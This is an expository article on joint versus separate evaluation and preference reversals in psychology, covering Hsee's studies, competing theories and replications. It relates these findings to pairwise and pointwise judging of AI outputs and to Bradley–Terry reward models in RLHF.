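# Joint and Separate Evaluation: How Preferences Change When Options Are Compared Side by Side

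## Judging an option alone or beside another

People sometimes rank two options one way when they judge each by itself and the opposite way when they see both together. Psychologists call this a joint-separate reversal, and they have found it in shopping, hiring, voting and charitable giving. This is a problem for anyone who treats a stated preference as a measurement of how good something is, including AI developers, who train language models on large numbers of such preferences.

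The standard example concerns second-hand music dictionaries. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students at two Chicago universities to imagine that they were music majors looking for a dictionary in a used book store, with between $10 and $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, but was otherwise like new. Each student received one of three questionnaires at random. One version described both dictionaries, and the other two described a single dictionary as the only one in the store. Every student answered the same question: how much would you pay? The website Read the Sequences gives the mean prices:

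| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |

Students who saw both dictionaries offered $8 more for the larger one, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce (t = 7.11, p < .001, where t is the gap divided by its standard error). Among students who saw only one, offers were $4 higher for the tidy dictionary, but the evidence for this gap is marginal (t = 1.69, p = .1), since chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in ten. Hsee also tested the reversal itself and found that the $12 shift between the two conditions was highly significant (t = 4.56, p < .001).

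The study gives strong evidence that seeing the dictionaries together changed their relative value, but only suggestive evidence that people who see one at a time favor the smaller one. The test of the reversal doesn't establish the second claim, because even if the students who saw one dictionary had valued the two equally, the shift would have been $8 and, with the same standard error, t would still have been about 3. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have another number to compare it with, whereas anyone can judge a torn cover.

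### Evaluation mode and response scale

Joint evaluation means judging two or more options presented together, while separate evaluation means judging one without seeing the others. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, treat the two modes as the ends of a continuum. In pure separate evaluation, different people see different options, as with the single-dictionary questionnaires. If one person sees the options in turn, the later judgments are partly comparisons, because the person may remember the earlier options. The paper's example is a home buyer who rejects a batch of houses and then looks at new ones singly as they come on the market. The buyer sees each new house alone but is still likely to compare it with the earlier ones. An experiment that shows every participant all the options in sequence is therefore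 a weaker test of separate evaluation than one that shows different options to different people.

Evaluation mode is distinct from response scale, the kind of answer a person gives, such as a price, a rating or a choice. This distinction separates the dictionary result from an older and better-known preference reversal. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet set a higher selling price on the second gamble. The usual explanation is that a feature counts for more when the answer is in the same units, so people give more weight to the size of the prize when naming a price than when choosing. As Hsee pointed out, this cannot explain the dictionary result, because every student answered in dollars and only the evaluation mode changed.

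Researchers can easily change the evaluation mode and the response scale at the same time. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White did so in the original demonstration of a joint-separate reversal, published in 1992. Participants who saw two settlements of a dispute with a neighbor said which was more acceptable, while those who saw settlements one at a time rated each on a scale. The reversal could therefore have come from the mode, the scale or a mixture of the two. The dictionary study improved on this design mainly by holding the scale constant.

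### Study designs and framing effects

In a between-subjects design, different people see different versions of a question, while in a within-subjects design the same people see all of them. The dictionary study uses both designs. Its joint gap compares two prices given by the same student, and its separate gap compares prices given by different students. Pure separate evaluation requires different people, because nobody can see the other option, but this makes the gap harder to estimate precisely. Some students are ready to spend more than others on any dictionary, and that variation largely cancels out when each student prices both but remains when different students price them. Calculated from the published figures, the standard error of the separate gap is about twice that of the joint gap, which is probably part of the reason the separate result is so much less certain.

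The choice of design also matters for framing effects, which are changes in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the familiar example of people choosing differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of a 10% mortality rate. In a between-subjects version, each person reads only one of these descriptions, while in a both-frames condition each person reads both, together or in turn.

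A condition that shows people both frames resembles joint evaluation, but the two differ in what counts as a mistake. A sensible buyer might prefer either of two dictionaries, because they are different objects. Two descriptions of one survival rate convey the same fact, so a person who chooses differently under each is inconsistent, whatever they value. Reading both descriptions gives the person a chance to notice this, but whether people do notice and then change their answers is an empirical question.

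### How people and models judge AI outputs

Developers use the same two modes when they ask people or other language models to judge a language model's output. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one output without seeing an alternative, for example on a scale from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs up or down. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs written for the same request and says which is better. Some interfaces also have the judge rate how much better it is, and some allow a tie.

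Pairwise comparison dominates in training. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly train on relative rankings and often keep individual ratings as supplementary information. Comparison is attractive partly because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score answers consistently. Lambert also warns that the chosen answer is only better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

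Developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer. It is usually a language model with an added layer that turns a request and a response into a single number. Developers can use that number to pick the best of several outputs for further training, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where they adjust a language model until its outputs score higher. A reward model usually learns from pairs of outputs but scores them one at a time, and users mostly see an answer without an alternative beside it. Judgments from joint evaluation therefore shape text that other people read in separate evaluation. If the two modes favor different answers, training could push a language model toward answers that win comparisons but are less satisfying to users who see only one.

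Work on AI outputs often confuses the mode of evaluation (joint or separate) with the response scale (rating or choice). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on ratings with those trained on choices. Annotators saw a request with two responses, rated each response on five-point scales, and then chose between the two. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. This is good evidence that a five-point scale is coarse, but it isn't evidence about separate evaluation, because annotators could see both responses when they rated them. Ratings labeled "pointwise" may also come from joint evaluation. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators gave what the study calls pointwise ratings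 to 100 responses, but they saw the responses in pairs.

An appendix to *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of the mode. Annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, either singly or with both responses of a pair in view. The researchers converted each pair of scores into a ranking and found that the two procedures disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. Because the scale was the same throughout, the mode seems to matter a good deal for AI outputs too. But the figure probably overstates how often the ranking reversed. If every comparison had a strict winner, 58% disagreement would be worse than chance. More likely, many pairs tied under one procedure and had a winner under the other.

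### The assumption of one fixed value

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that item A beats item B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an item is e raised to the power r, where r can be any number, the probability becomes the logistic function of the difference between the two values:

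P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two options have equal values, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A leads by one point, its chance of winning is about 73%, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Only the differences between values matter, so adding ten to every value would not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model's numbers to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

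In this formula, r(A) depends only on the output and the request it answers, not on whether another output was in view. A joint-separate reversal contradicts that. The students who saw both dictionaries priced them as though the larger one had the higher r, while the students who saw one at a time priced them, on average, as though the tidy one did, so no single pair of r values can fit both groups' prices.

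The Bradley–Terry formula describes comparisons, and it could easily fit the answers of the students who saw both dictionaries. The conflict is with the broader assumption that the value learned from comparisons is the value an output has in general. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) calls this assumption method independence. Judgments from different annotators, framings and contexts are supposed to reveal the same underlying values, so that one label per pair would be enough. Practitioners know that this is an idealization. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, describes the Bradley–Terry model as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

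Comparisons alone can also violate the formula. Suppose people prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its tone. Then r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A), which is impossible. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, says such cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. Training still produces scores in these cases. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that these scores are the closest fit the formula allows, with more weight on the pairs that judges compared more often. The scores therefore depend partly on which outputs were shown together.

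A perfect fit also doesn't show that the judges attended to the right things. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzes judges who habitually favor certain properties, such as familiar formats or concise answers. The habit adds a fixed bonus to each output that has the favored property, so the choices remain free of cycles and the formula fits them exactly, but the fitted value includes the bonus. When the difference in bonus outweighs the difference in quality that the judges noticed, the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order, and checking for cycles will not detect the error.

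How much this matters in practice depends on the kind of judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are concerned about ambiguous or value-laden cases, where people construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, and where a reward model may learn framing effects as though they were human values. The dictionaries resemble these cases in that neither was better on every count, so people's judgments depended on which attribute they gave more weight.

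In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) disputes the natural assumption that side-by-side judgments are better informed, and leaves open whether either mode is reliable. He describes a different danger in each mode, in a passage that Conversable Economist quotes in a 2018 post of the same title. People who judge an option alone may ignore an important attribute because they cannot tell a good value from a bad one. People who judge two options together may give too much weight to an unimportant attribute because the difference is so easy to see. Length, formatting and a confident tone are all easy to see in an AI output, which raises the question of whether comparing two outputs side by side reduces their influence or increases it. A second question is whether showing a person both framings of the same facts removes the framing effect.

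## Theories of why the ranking changes

Psychologists and economists have proposed several reasons why comparing options changes how people rank them. Some imply that comparison weakens the influence of a feature such as length, and others that comparison strengthens it. The evaluability hypothesis, Hsee's explanation of the dictionary prices, has the most direct experimental support.

### What a value means on its own

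The hypothesis concerns attributes that people care about and for which they know whether higher or lower values are better. Hsee and colleagues describe each attribute with an evaluation function, a curve showing how good each value seems to someone who sees it alone. In their example, two business school applicants are identical except that one scored 610 on the admission test and the other 590. Anyone who sees both applicants and knows that higher scores are better will favor the one with 610. If a different assessor sees each applicant, the result depends on what the assessors know about the test.

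Assessors who know only that higher is better cannot tell whether 610 is good. The paper assumes that their ratings will be neutral on average, though individual ratings may vary widely. The evaluation function is then flat, and the two applicants receive about the same average rating.

If the assessors also know which score is neutral, usually the average, the function becomes a step. Scores above the neutral point seem good and scores below it seem bad, but how far above or below it they are hardly matters. Applicants with scores of 590 and 610 both seem good if the average is 500, but if it is 600, the one with 590 seems bad.

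People who know the best and worst possible scores can judge where any score falls between them, so they rate a higher score more favorably anywhere in the range. A given difference affects their ratings more when the range is narrow, because 20 points is a fifth of a range from 550 to 650 but only a twentieth of a range from 400 to 800.

Real evaluation functions only approximate these shapes. Even people who know nothing about a test will assume that a score of zero is bad, which tilts the flat line a little. People who know only the average still guess that 700 is further above it than 601, so the step becomes more like an S-curve. The sloped line also tends to become an S-curve, because people who know only the range often treat its midpoint as the average.

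Evaluability depends on the judge as well as the attribute. An admissions officer may be able to tell whether a test score is good when a parent cannot. Judges also need to know more than what the units mean. A traveler knows how much $50 is, but may have no idea whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. Attributes with only two possible values, such as whether a vase is broken, are usually easy to judge, since anyone who sees one value knows whether it is the better or the worse of the two.

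Joint evaluation supplies a reference value for every attribute, which helps much more with attributes that are hard to judge alone than with those that are already easy. Hsee therefore predicted that if a reversal occurs, the option that is better on the hard attribute should win when people judge the two together, and the option that is better on the easy attribute should win when they judge each alone. He predicted no reversal when both attributes are hard to judge or both are easy, because their relative influence would then stay the same. Researchers can test the hypothesis by giving people more or less information about an attribute.

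The hypothesis needs an addition when the options come from different categories and share no obvious attributes. Hsee and colleagues take it from norm theory, which holds that a person who considers something alone compares it with what is typical of its kind. In separate evaluation, each option's category therefore supplies the missing reference value, and that value differs between the options. A rare cancer may seem minor beside other human diseases, while a threat to coral reefs may seem serious beside other environmental problems. Someone who sees both problems may still decide that the cancer matters more.

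*General Evaluability Theory* (Hsee and Zhang, 2010) extended the hypothesis into a broader account of when people react to differences in something they care about, such as income or the price of gas. *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation* (Lu and Hsee, 2018) lists the three factors that determine evaluability in that account: the evaluation mode, the person's knowledge of the attribute, and the attribute's nature, meaning whether people have an inborn scale for it or have to learn one. People have an inborn scale for temperature, so they can tell that a room is too cold without visiting another, but the size of a diamond means little to them until they have looked at other diamonds.

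The three factors interact, so comparison should matter most when a person has neither an inborn scale nor much knowledge. The gap between joint and separate judgments can therefore roughly measure how evaluable something is. *On the Evaluability of Effort* uses the gap this way and reports that people judged the effort of memory and movement tasks much the same in both modes, but judged the effort of perceptual tasks differently.

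### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that two options differ on attribute x, which is hard to judge alone, and attribute y, which is easy. A judge values each option by the formula

Value = 0.6 × slope × x + 0.4 × y

The weights show that the judge cares more about x than about y. The slope measures how well the judge can tell good values of x from bad ones. Option J has x = 0.9 and y = 0.4, while option S has x = 0.3 and y = 0.8.

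| Slope on x | Value of J | Value of S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (each option alone) | 0.268 | 0.356 | S |
| 1 (both options together) | 0.70 | 0.50 | J |
| 0 (judge cannot perceive x in either mode) | 0.16 | 0.32 | S |

In this account, the judge gives the attributes the same weights, 0.6 and 0.4, in joint and separate evaluation. The ranking changes only because comparison lets the judge notice a difference on x.

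J's lead over S equals 0.36 × slope − 0.16, which is zero at a slope of about 0.44. A reversal therefore occurs only if comparison raises the slope from below 0.44 to above it. If J had x = 0.5 instead of 0.9, S would rank higher in both modes, though its lead would shrink from 0.136 to 0.04. So an experiment with no reversal may still be consistent with the hypothesis if the gap moves in the predicted direction.

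The last row of the table matters most for AI outputs. Let x be factual accuracy and y be style, and suppose that S contains an error the judge can't recognize. A buyer who sees two dictionaries side by side has two numbers to compare, but a reader who sees two biographies side by side can't tell from them which date of birth is right. At best, the reader notices that the texts disagree and that one of them must be wrong. If the reader doesn't check, style decides the outcome in both joint and separate evaluation.

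Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Points as Information*, derive something close to this slope from uncertainty about value. In their model, a judge estimates an attribute's worth as λ × impression + (1 − λ) × prior expectation, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as impressions become less reliable. An attribute that is hard to judge has a low λ, so all its values seem close to what the judge expected. A second option adds a signal about which of the two is better, and this signal moves the estimate most where the judge was least certain. The signal can also be noisy. For an error that nobody can detect, it would be pure noise, and comparison would again add nothing.

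A slope of zero may be too optimistic, because people don't always ignore an attribute they cannot judge. According to *Interattribute evaluation theory* (2019), people who lack a reference value for one attribute may infer the missing judgment from another attribute of the same option. They do this more when they believe the two attributes are correlated, when the first is hard to evaluate, and when the two come in different formats. Accuracy and style seem to fit these conditions well. If the judge in the example assumes that x equals y, J is worth 0.40 and S is worth 0.80. S's lead grows from 0.16 to 0.40 because style now counts both for itself and as evidence of accuracy.

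### Attributes that line up

In other theories, comparing options changes how much weight people give each attribute. One of the oldest comes from Slovic and MacPhillamy, who in 1974 asked people to predict which of two students would earn higher college grades. Each student had two scores, one on a measure available for both students and one on a measure available only for that student. People gave more weight to the shared measure. A natural explanation is that subtracting one score from another on the same scale is easier than trading off scores on different scales.

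In a related argument, Nowlis and Simonson (1997) distinguished attributes that people can compare directly, such as price, from "enriched" attributes such as brand, which mean more on their own but are harder to compare. In an experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, participants saw several products at once and either chose one or rated how likely they were to buy each. Choosers tended to favor cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while raters tended to favor better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. Both groups were in joint evaluation, so the difference must have come from the response scale.

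The difference also did not shrink when participants learned that microwave prices ranged from $99 to $299. If people had been unable to judge a price, this information should have reduced the difference, but most people already know roughly what a microwave costs. Hsee and colleagues accept that a separate mechanism is at work, and add that the wide range may have made the $40 gap look smaller. The experiment suggests that asking people which of two AI answers is better could lead them to give more weight to directly comparable features than they would when rating the same answers side by side.

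The matching account and the evaluability hypothesis often make the same prediction. Length is hard to judge alone, because few people know how many words an answer should have, but it is easy to line up. Both accounts therefore imply that length will count for more in comparison, at least among judges who think longer is better. That qualification matters because the evaluability hypothesis assumes that people know which direction is better, and with length they may not. The predictions differ for attributes that are easy both to judge alone and to line up, such as a familiar price. The evaluability hypothesis implies that comparison will add little to their influence, while the matching account implies that it will add a good deal.

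Rankings can also change when no attribute is hard to evaluate. In one explanation Hsee mentions, people who judge an option alone value each attribute and add up the results, while people who see two options find the difference on each attribute and then value the differences. These methods can produce different rankings when each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before.

In the dispute between neighbors, one settlement paid $600 to the participant and $800 to the neighbor, and another paid $500 to each. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an amount feels as large as its square root. When the settlements are judged separately, the participant's payoffs differ by √600 − √500, or about 2.1. When they are judged together, the $100 difference feels like √100, or 10. The $200 shortfall relative to the neighbor feels like √200, or about 14.1, in both cases, because the other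 settlement has no shortfall. Joint evaluation therefore makes the participant's own payoff almost five times as influential without changing the influence of fairness, even though dollar amounts are familiar to everyone.

### Contrast and range

Economists have built models in which attention determines the weights. In Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, an attribute is salient when an option's value on it stands out from the average of the available options. If a is the option's value and ā is the average, their example of a contrast formula is

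σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

A value becomes more salient as it moves away from the average and less salient when all the values rise by the same amount, much as a $10 gap is easier to overlook between expensive things than between cheap ones.

Their example is a buyer who thinks a French syrah is 50% better than an Australian shiraz. The wines cost $20 and $10 in a shop, and $60 and $50 in a restaurant. Suppose the buyer values their quality at $30 and $20. For the syrah, the contrast in quality is 5/55, or 0.09, in both places. The contrast in price is 5/35, or 0.14, in the shop, but only 5/115, or 0.04, in the restaurant. Price therefore stands out more than quality in the shop, but less in the restaurant. The same is true of the shiraz.

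The more salient attribute then receives a weight of 2/(1 + δ) and the other a weight of 2δ/(1 + δ), where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 there is no distortion. At δ = 0.5 the weights are 1.33 and 0.67, so the salient attribute counts twice as much as the other. Without distortion, this buyer would be indifferent between the wines in both the shop and the restaurant, because the syrah is worth $10 more and costs $10 more. With δ = 0.5, the buyer prefers the shiraz by $6.67 in the shop and the syrah by the same amount in the restaurant.

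The formula explains little about separate evaluation, because when only one option is available, it is its own average and every contrast is zero. In *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) review a later version of the model that addresses this by adding memory. In this version, people compare an option with the normal values they recall for similar things, and surprising values attract attention.

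That version also covers attributes that are not on display. A person may not think of a hidden attribute, and if they do, they use a remembered normal value in place of the real one. If one text contains a hidden error, even a judge who remembers to consider accuracy would assume that both texts are as accurate as such texts usually are, so accuracy would not affect the comparison. The visible difference in style still would, and a strong contrast would give it extra weight. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect comparison to increase the influence of an unimportant feature. The evaluability hypothesis gives no such reason when the feature is already easy to judge.

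Two simpler theories, focusing and relative thinking, make opposite assumptions about how an attribute's weight depends on its range, the difference in value between the best and worst available options on that attribute. In the focusing model of Kőszegi and Szeidl (2013), a wider range raises the weight because large differences draw attention. In the relative thinking model of Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2021), a wider range lowers the weight because any fixed difference looks smaller against it. Under relative thinking, a larger difference still has a larger total effect, but the effect grows less than proportionally.

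Focusing favors an answer with one large advantage, while relative thinking favors an answer with several small ones. Suppose answer A is visibly 6 points better on correctness, and answer B is 2 points better on each of layout, tone and brevity. With equal weights, they tie at 6 points each. If focusing makes each weight equal to the range, A's advantage becomes 6 × 6 = 36 and B's becomes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. If relative thinking makes each weight one divided by the square root of the range, A's advantage becomes about 2.4 and B's about 4.2.

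The experimental evidence is split between relative thinking and focusing. Somerville (2022), in *Range‐Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, varied the prices of high-quality and low-quality versions of several products in a laboratory, and participants' choices fitted relative thinking. *Differences Attract* (2021) supports focusing, because people in its experiments became more likely to choose an option when the researchers added others that widened the gap on that option's strongest attribute. The effect was weaker when the options appeared as numbers instead of graphs. Prices are numbers, so the format may explain part of the disagreement. The number of attributes could matter too, since people who face many attributes may attend only to those with the widest ranges.

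It is unclear which result would apply to prose, which is neither a price nor a graph. Ordinary pairwise comparisons of AI outputs are poorly suited to finding out, because with only two options, the range of an attribute is the difference between them. A researcher would need a third option to widen the range while holding that difference fixed.

### Reasons and wants

Comparison may also change which attributes people feel justified in considering. In 2019 Li and Hsee distinguished evaluability from justifiability, which is whether a person can defend using an attribute as a reason. In their account, joint evaluation gives more weight to attributes that are hard to judge alone and less to those that are hard to defend.

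Lu and Hsee give a hiring example in which an attractive candidate with little experience wins in separate evaluation, and a plain-looking candidate with more experience wins in joint evaluation. Experience may have gained weight because comparison made it easier to judge, or looks may have lost weight because choosing on looks is embarrassing when a better-qualified person is also being considered. Either change could produce the reversal, so the reversal alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

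People's own reports of how easily they judged each option provide some evidence about the evaluability explanation. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* reports an experiment in which people who saw several charity projects together rated the one furthest from its fundraising goal 1.22 points needier than the one closest to it. Among people who saw only one project, the difference was 0.25 points, which is within the range of chance. Yet participants said the furthest project's need was equally easy to judge in both modes, and only the closest project's need was easier to judge in comparison. This suggests that evaluability is at most part of the explanation, although people may not be good at reporting how easily they judged something.

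Hsee's earlier idea of elastic justification explains why the evaluation mode should matter. People give in to considerations they cannot defend when it is unclear what they ought to do, and this is often unclear when they judge one option alone. People offered more for a better video recorder than for cleaner air in Denver when each was presented alone, but less when they saw both. Hsee suggests that elastic justification may explain this, since paying for the recorder seems harmless until people see the alternative.

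In 1998, Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni proposed more broadly that what people want to do has more influence in separate evaluation, and what they think they should do has more influence in joint evaluation. In the dispute between neighbors, they treat equality as what people want and the larger payoff as what people think they should choose. This may seem backwards to anyone who thinks of fairness as a duty, which illustrates Hsee and colleagues' objection that researchers often cannot tell in advance which attribute is which. It is unclear, for example, whether a programmer's grade average is something an employer wants to reward or thinks they should reward. The account also doesn't explain why a reversal disappeared in one of Hsee's experiments once people learned the range of an unfamiliar attribute. Hsee and colleagues nevertheless accept it as a possible explanation for conflicts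 between money and fairness.

Some evidence about how people think in joint and separate evaluation fits the want-should account. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* cites research in which joint evaluation took longer, involved more comparison between attributes, and relied less on feeling. But the paper also points out that the easy-to-judge attribute in these studies is often a quality, while the hard-to-judge one is almost always a quantity. A dictionary's torn cover, for example, is easier to judge than its number of entries and also more likely to produce a feeling. Studies with this pattern cannot distinguish the evaluability hypothesis from an account based on feelings and reasons.

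### Two answers that differ in style and accuracy

Suppose a judge reads two answers to the same question. One is plain and correct, and the other is longer, better laid out and more confident but contains an error that the judge cannot detect. None of these theories implies that comparing the answers would reveal the error, so the polished answer should be rated higher in separate evaluation and probably in joint evaluation too. The theories differ on how comparison affects the size of its lead.

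| Theory | Effect of comparison on the polished answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Evaluability | Little change from tone and layout, which are easy to judge alone; an increase from length if judges think longer is better |
| Inference from other attributes | No correction, because judges can infer accuracy from polish in either mode |
| Matching of attributes | An increase from features that line up, such as length or the number of headings |
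| Salience | An increase when the contrast in style is strong |
| Focusing | An increase, mostly from the style feature on which the answers differ most |
| Relative thinking | A larger boost from several small style advantages than from one big advantage of the same total size |
| Justifiability | A decrease if judges regard style as a poor reason for choosing |
| Want-should | A decrease if judges enjoy the polish but think they should go by accuracy; with no visible difference in accuracy, they may guess or call a tie |

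## Laboratory experiments and their replications

In most of the experiments behind these theories, students judged hypothetical items. The experiments vary widely in how well they isolate the effect of comparison, and other researchers have since repeated several of them with larger samples.

### Settlements and job offers

The original demonstration is one of the hardest to interpret. In *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) asked participants to imagine a dispute with a neighbor over a vacant lot between their houses. The two owners had to divide either the money from selling the lot or a tax bill on it, and participants judged settlements that varied in what each owner would receive or pay.

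Hsee and colleagues report that when participants saw both of the settlements described earlier, 75% said that $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor was more acceptable than $500 each. When participants rated settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split a higher rating.

The second percentage counts people who rated one settlement above the other, so each participant must have rated both, and the evaluations were not purely separate. But remembering earlier settlements should have made the two conditions more alike, so it probably weakened the reversal rather than causing it. A bigger problem is that participants chose between settlements in one condition and rated them in the other.

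A 1993 study by Lowenthal has the same flaw. One imaginary candidate for Congress would bring 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanor conviction, while the other would bring 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. Participants who saw both voted for the first, but participants who judged the candidates separately rated the second more favorably.

In 1994, Bazerman and other colleagues found similar reversals among business students considering job offers, some with better pay and others with fairer treatment. These results fit the evaluability hypothesis less well than the dictionary prices do. Hsee and colleagues accept that business students must have had some idea of normal salaries, so pay wasn't hard to judge on its own. They suggest that seeing two salaries made pay even easier to judge.

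### Hiring a programmer

Hsee kept the response scale constant in a study of hiring. He asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine owning a consulting firm that needed a programmer who could use a language called KY and planned to pay between $20,000 and $40,000 a year. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the past two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Each student saw one or both candidates and named a salary for each one they saw.

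Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated this study with 896 Americans recruited online. Participants answered on an 11-point scale from $50,000 or less to $150,000 or more, in steps of $10,000. The table gives the average answers in both studies.

| | 70 programs, 3.0 average | 10 programs, 4.9 average |
|---|---|---|
| Hsee, one candidate seen | $26,800 | $32,700 |
| Hsee, both seen | $33,200 | $31,200 |
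| Wong and Feldman, one candidate seen | 3.89 points | 4.94 points |
| Wong and Feldman, both seen | 4.80 points | 4.90 points |

Among Hsee's students who saw only one candidate, offers were $5,900 higher for the candidate with better grades, a gap that chance would very rarely produce (t = 5.50, p < .001). Students who saw both candidates offered $2,000 more to the experienced one, but the evidence for this gap is marginal (t = 1.65, p = .1). In the dictionary study, the evidence was weaker for the gap in separate evaluation. The reversal was statistically significant in both studies (t = 4.94 for the candidates), but that does not establish the weaker gap in either one.

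The hiring study improves on the dictionary study in two other ways. First, both of the programmers' attributes are numbers. In the dictionary study, the attribute that was easier to judge, whether the cover was torn, had only two possible values, while the number of entries could vary widely. Second, Hsee checked which attribute was easier to judge. Students who had seen one candidate rated from 1 to 4 how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant. Their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience.

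Wong and Feldman's study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they collected data. They repeated seven experiments from a 1999 review of choice bracketing, the idea that people decide differently depending on whether they consider choices one at a time or together. One of the seven was Hsee's hiring study, and most of the others were about topics such as bets, budgets and desserts.

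The result replicated for separate evaluation but not for joint evaluation. Among people who saw one candidate, offers were about $10,500 higher for the one with better grades, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations (g), compared with 1.28 in Hsee's study. People who saw both candidates offered them almost the same salary, with about $1,000 more for the one with better grades (g = 0.05, p = .58). Wong and Feldman analyzed these joint answers as though different people had given them, which makes a small difference harder to detect, but the difference was very small in any case.

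Comparison still changed the candidates' relative value. The average offer to the candidate with better grades hardly changed between conditions, while the average offer to the experienced candidate was about $9,000 higher when people saw both. The shift is about 3.7 standard errors, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evaluability hypothesis implies this pattern when comparison gives experience more influence, but not enough to change which candidate people value more.

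Wong and Feldman consider whether the reversal is missing because participants who were used to grades out of four misread grades out of five, although the question stated the scale. They think it more likely that people's views of such candidates have changed since the 1990s.

If they are right, the result depends on how much people care about each attribute, which most of these experiments don't measure. González-Vallejo and Moran revisited the evaluability hypothesis in a 2001 paper on attribute importance. In the worked example above, the judge gave a weight of 0.6 to the hard attribute and 0.4 to the easy one. If only the weights change, and they still add up to 1, the ranking reverses only when the weight on the hard attribute is between 0.40 and about 0.77. Below that range, the option with the better easy attribute ranks higher in both modes, and above it the other option does. Wong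 and Feldman's participants valued the two candidates about equally when they saw both, which would put them near the bottom of the range.

### Replacing comparison with information

If comparison changes people's rankings by helping them understand what a number means, explaining the number should have a similar effect. Hsee and colleagues tested the simplest form of this idea in their 1999 paper, with a single attribute and no joint evaluation. They asked 294 students to rate the college potential of an imaginary foreign applicant, Jane, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Jane had taken an Academic Potential Exam in her own country. The researchers told every student that the exam was a good measure of potential and that higher scores were better.

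The questionnaire had 12 versions, which combined four possible scores with three levels of information. Some students learned nothing more about the exam, some learned that the average score was 1,250, and some learned that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400. Each student saw only one version. The average ratings were:

| Information about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
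|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Lowest and highest scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no further information rated Jane only 0.7 points higher when she had the highest score than when she had the lowest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among students who knew the average score, the difference was 2.3 points, most of it between 1,200 and 1,300, the scores on either side of the average. Among students who knew the range of scores, the difference was 5.3 points, and each increase in the score raised the rating significantly.

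These ratings roughly match the flat line, the step and the slope in Hsee and colleagues' theory. The evidence for the flat line is the weakest, because only about 25 students saw each version and the ratings rose a little with each score. Hsee and colleagues suspect that the ratings rose because students drew on what they knew about other tests.

In his 1996 paper, Hsee had already tried to induce a preference reversal. He asked 98 students to price two televisions with ratings for picture clarity and warranty. One television scored 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other scored 40 and 18. At first the students knew only that higher ratings were better, so both ratings were hard to judge alone. They offered more for the television with the clearer picture in both joint and separate evaluation, although the difference in separate evaluation was not significant.

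Hsee then told the same students that the warranty rating was the length of the warranty in months. In separate evaluation, the television with the longer warranty now got higher offers, while in joint evaluation the one with the clearer picture still did. The reversal was significant (t = 3.47, p < .01), but the gap in separate evaluation was not (t = 1.56, p = .12). Every student answered the two versions in the same order, so some of the change may have come from answering a second time.

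The CD changer study avoids that problem because different students received different information. Hsee asked 202 students what they would pay for one or both of two machines that play several compact discs. The machines had the same brand and warranty. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students learned that less distortion meant better sound. Some also learned that ratings for most CD changers ran from 0.002% at best to 0.012% at worst.

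| | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Range not given, one machine seen | $212 | $256 |
| Range not given, both seen | $228 | $204 |
| Range given, one machine seen | $222 | $177 |
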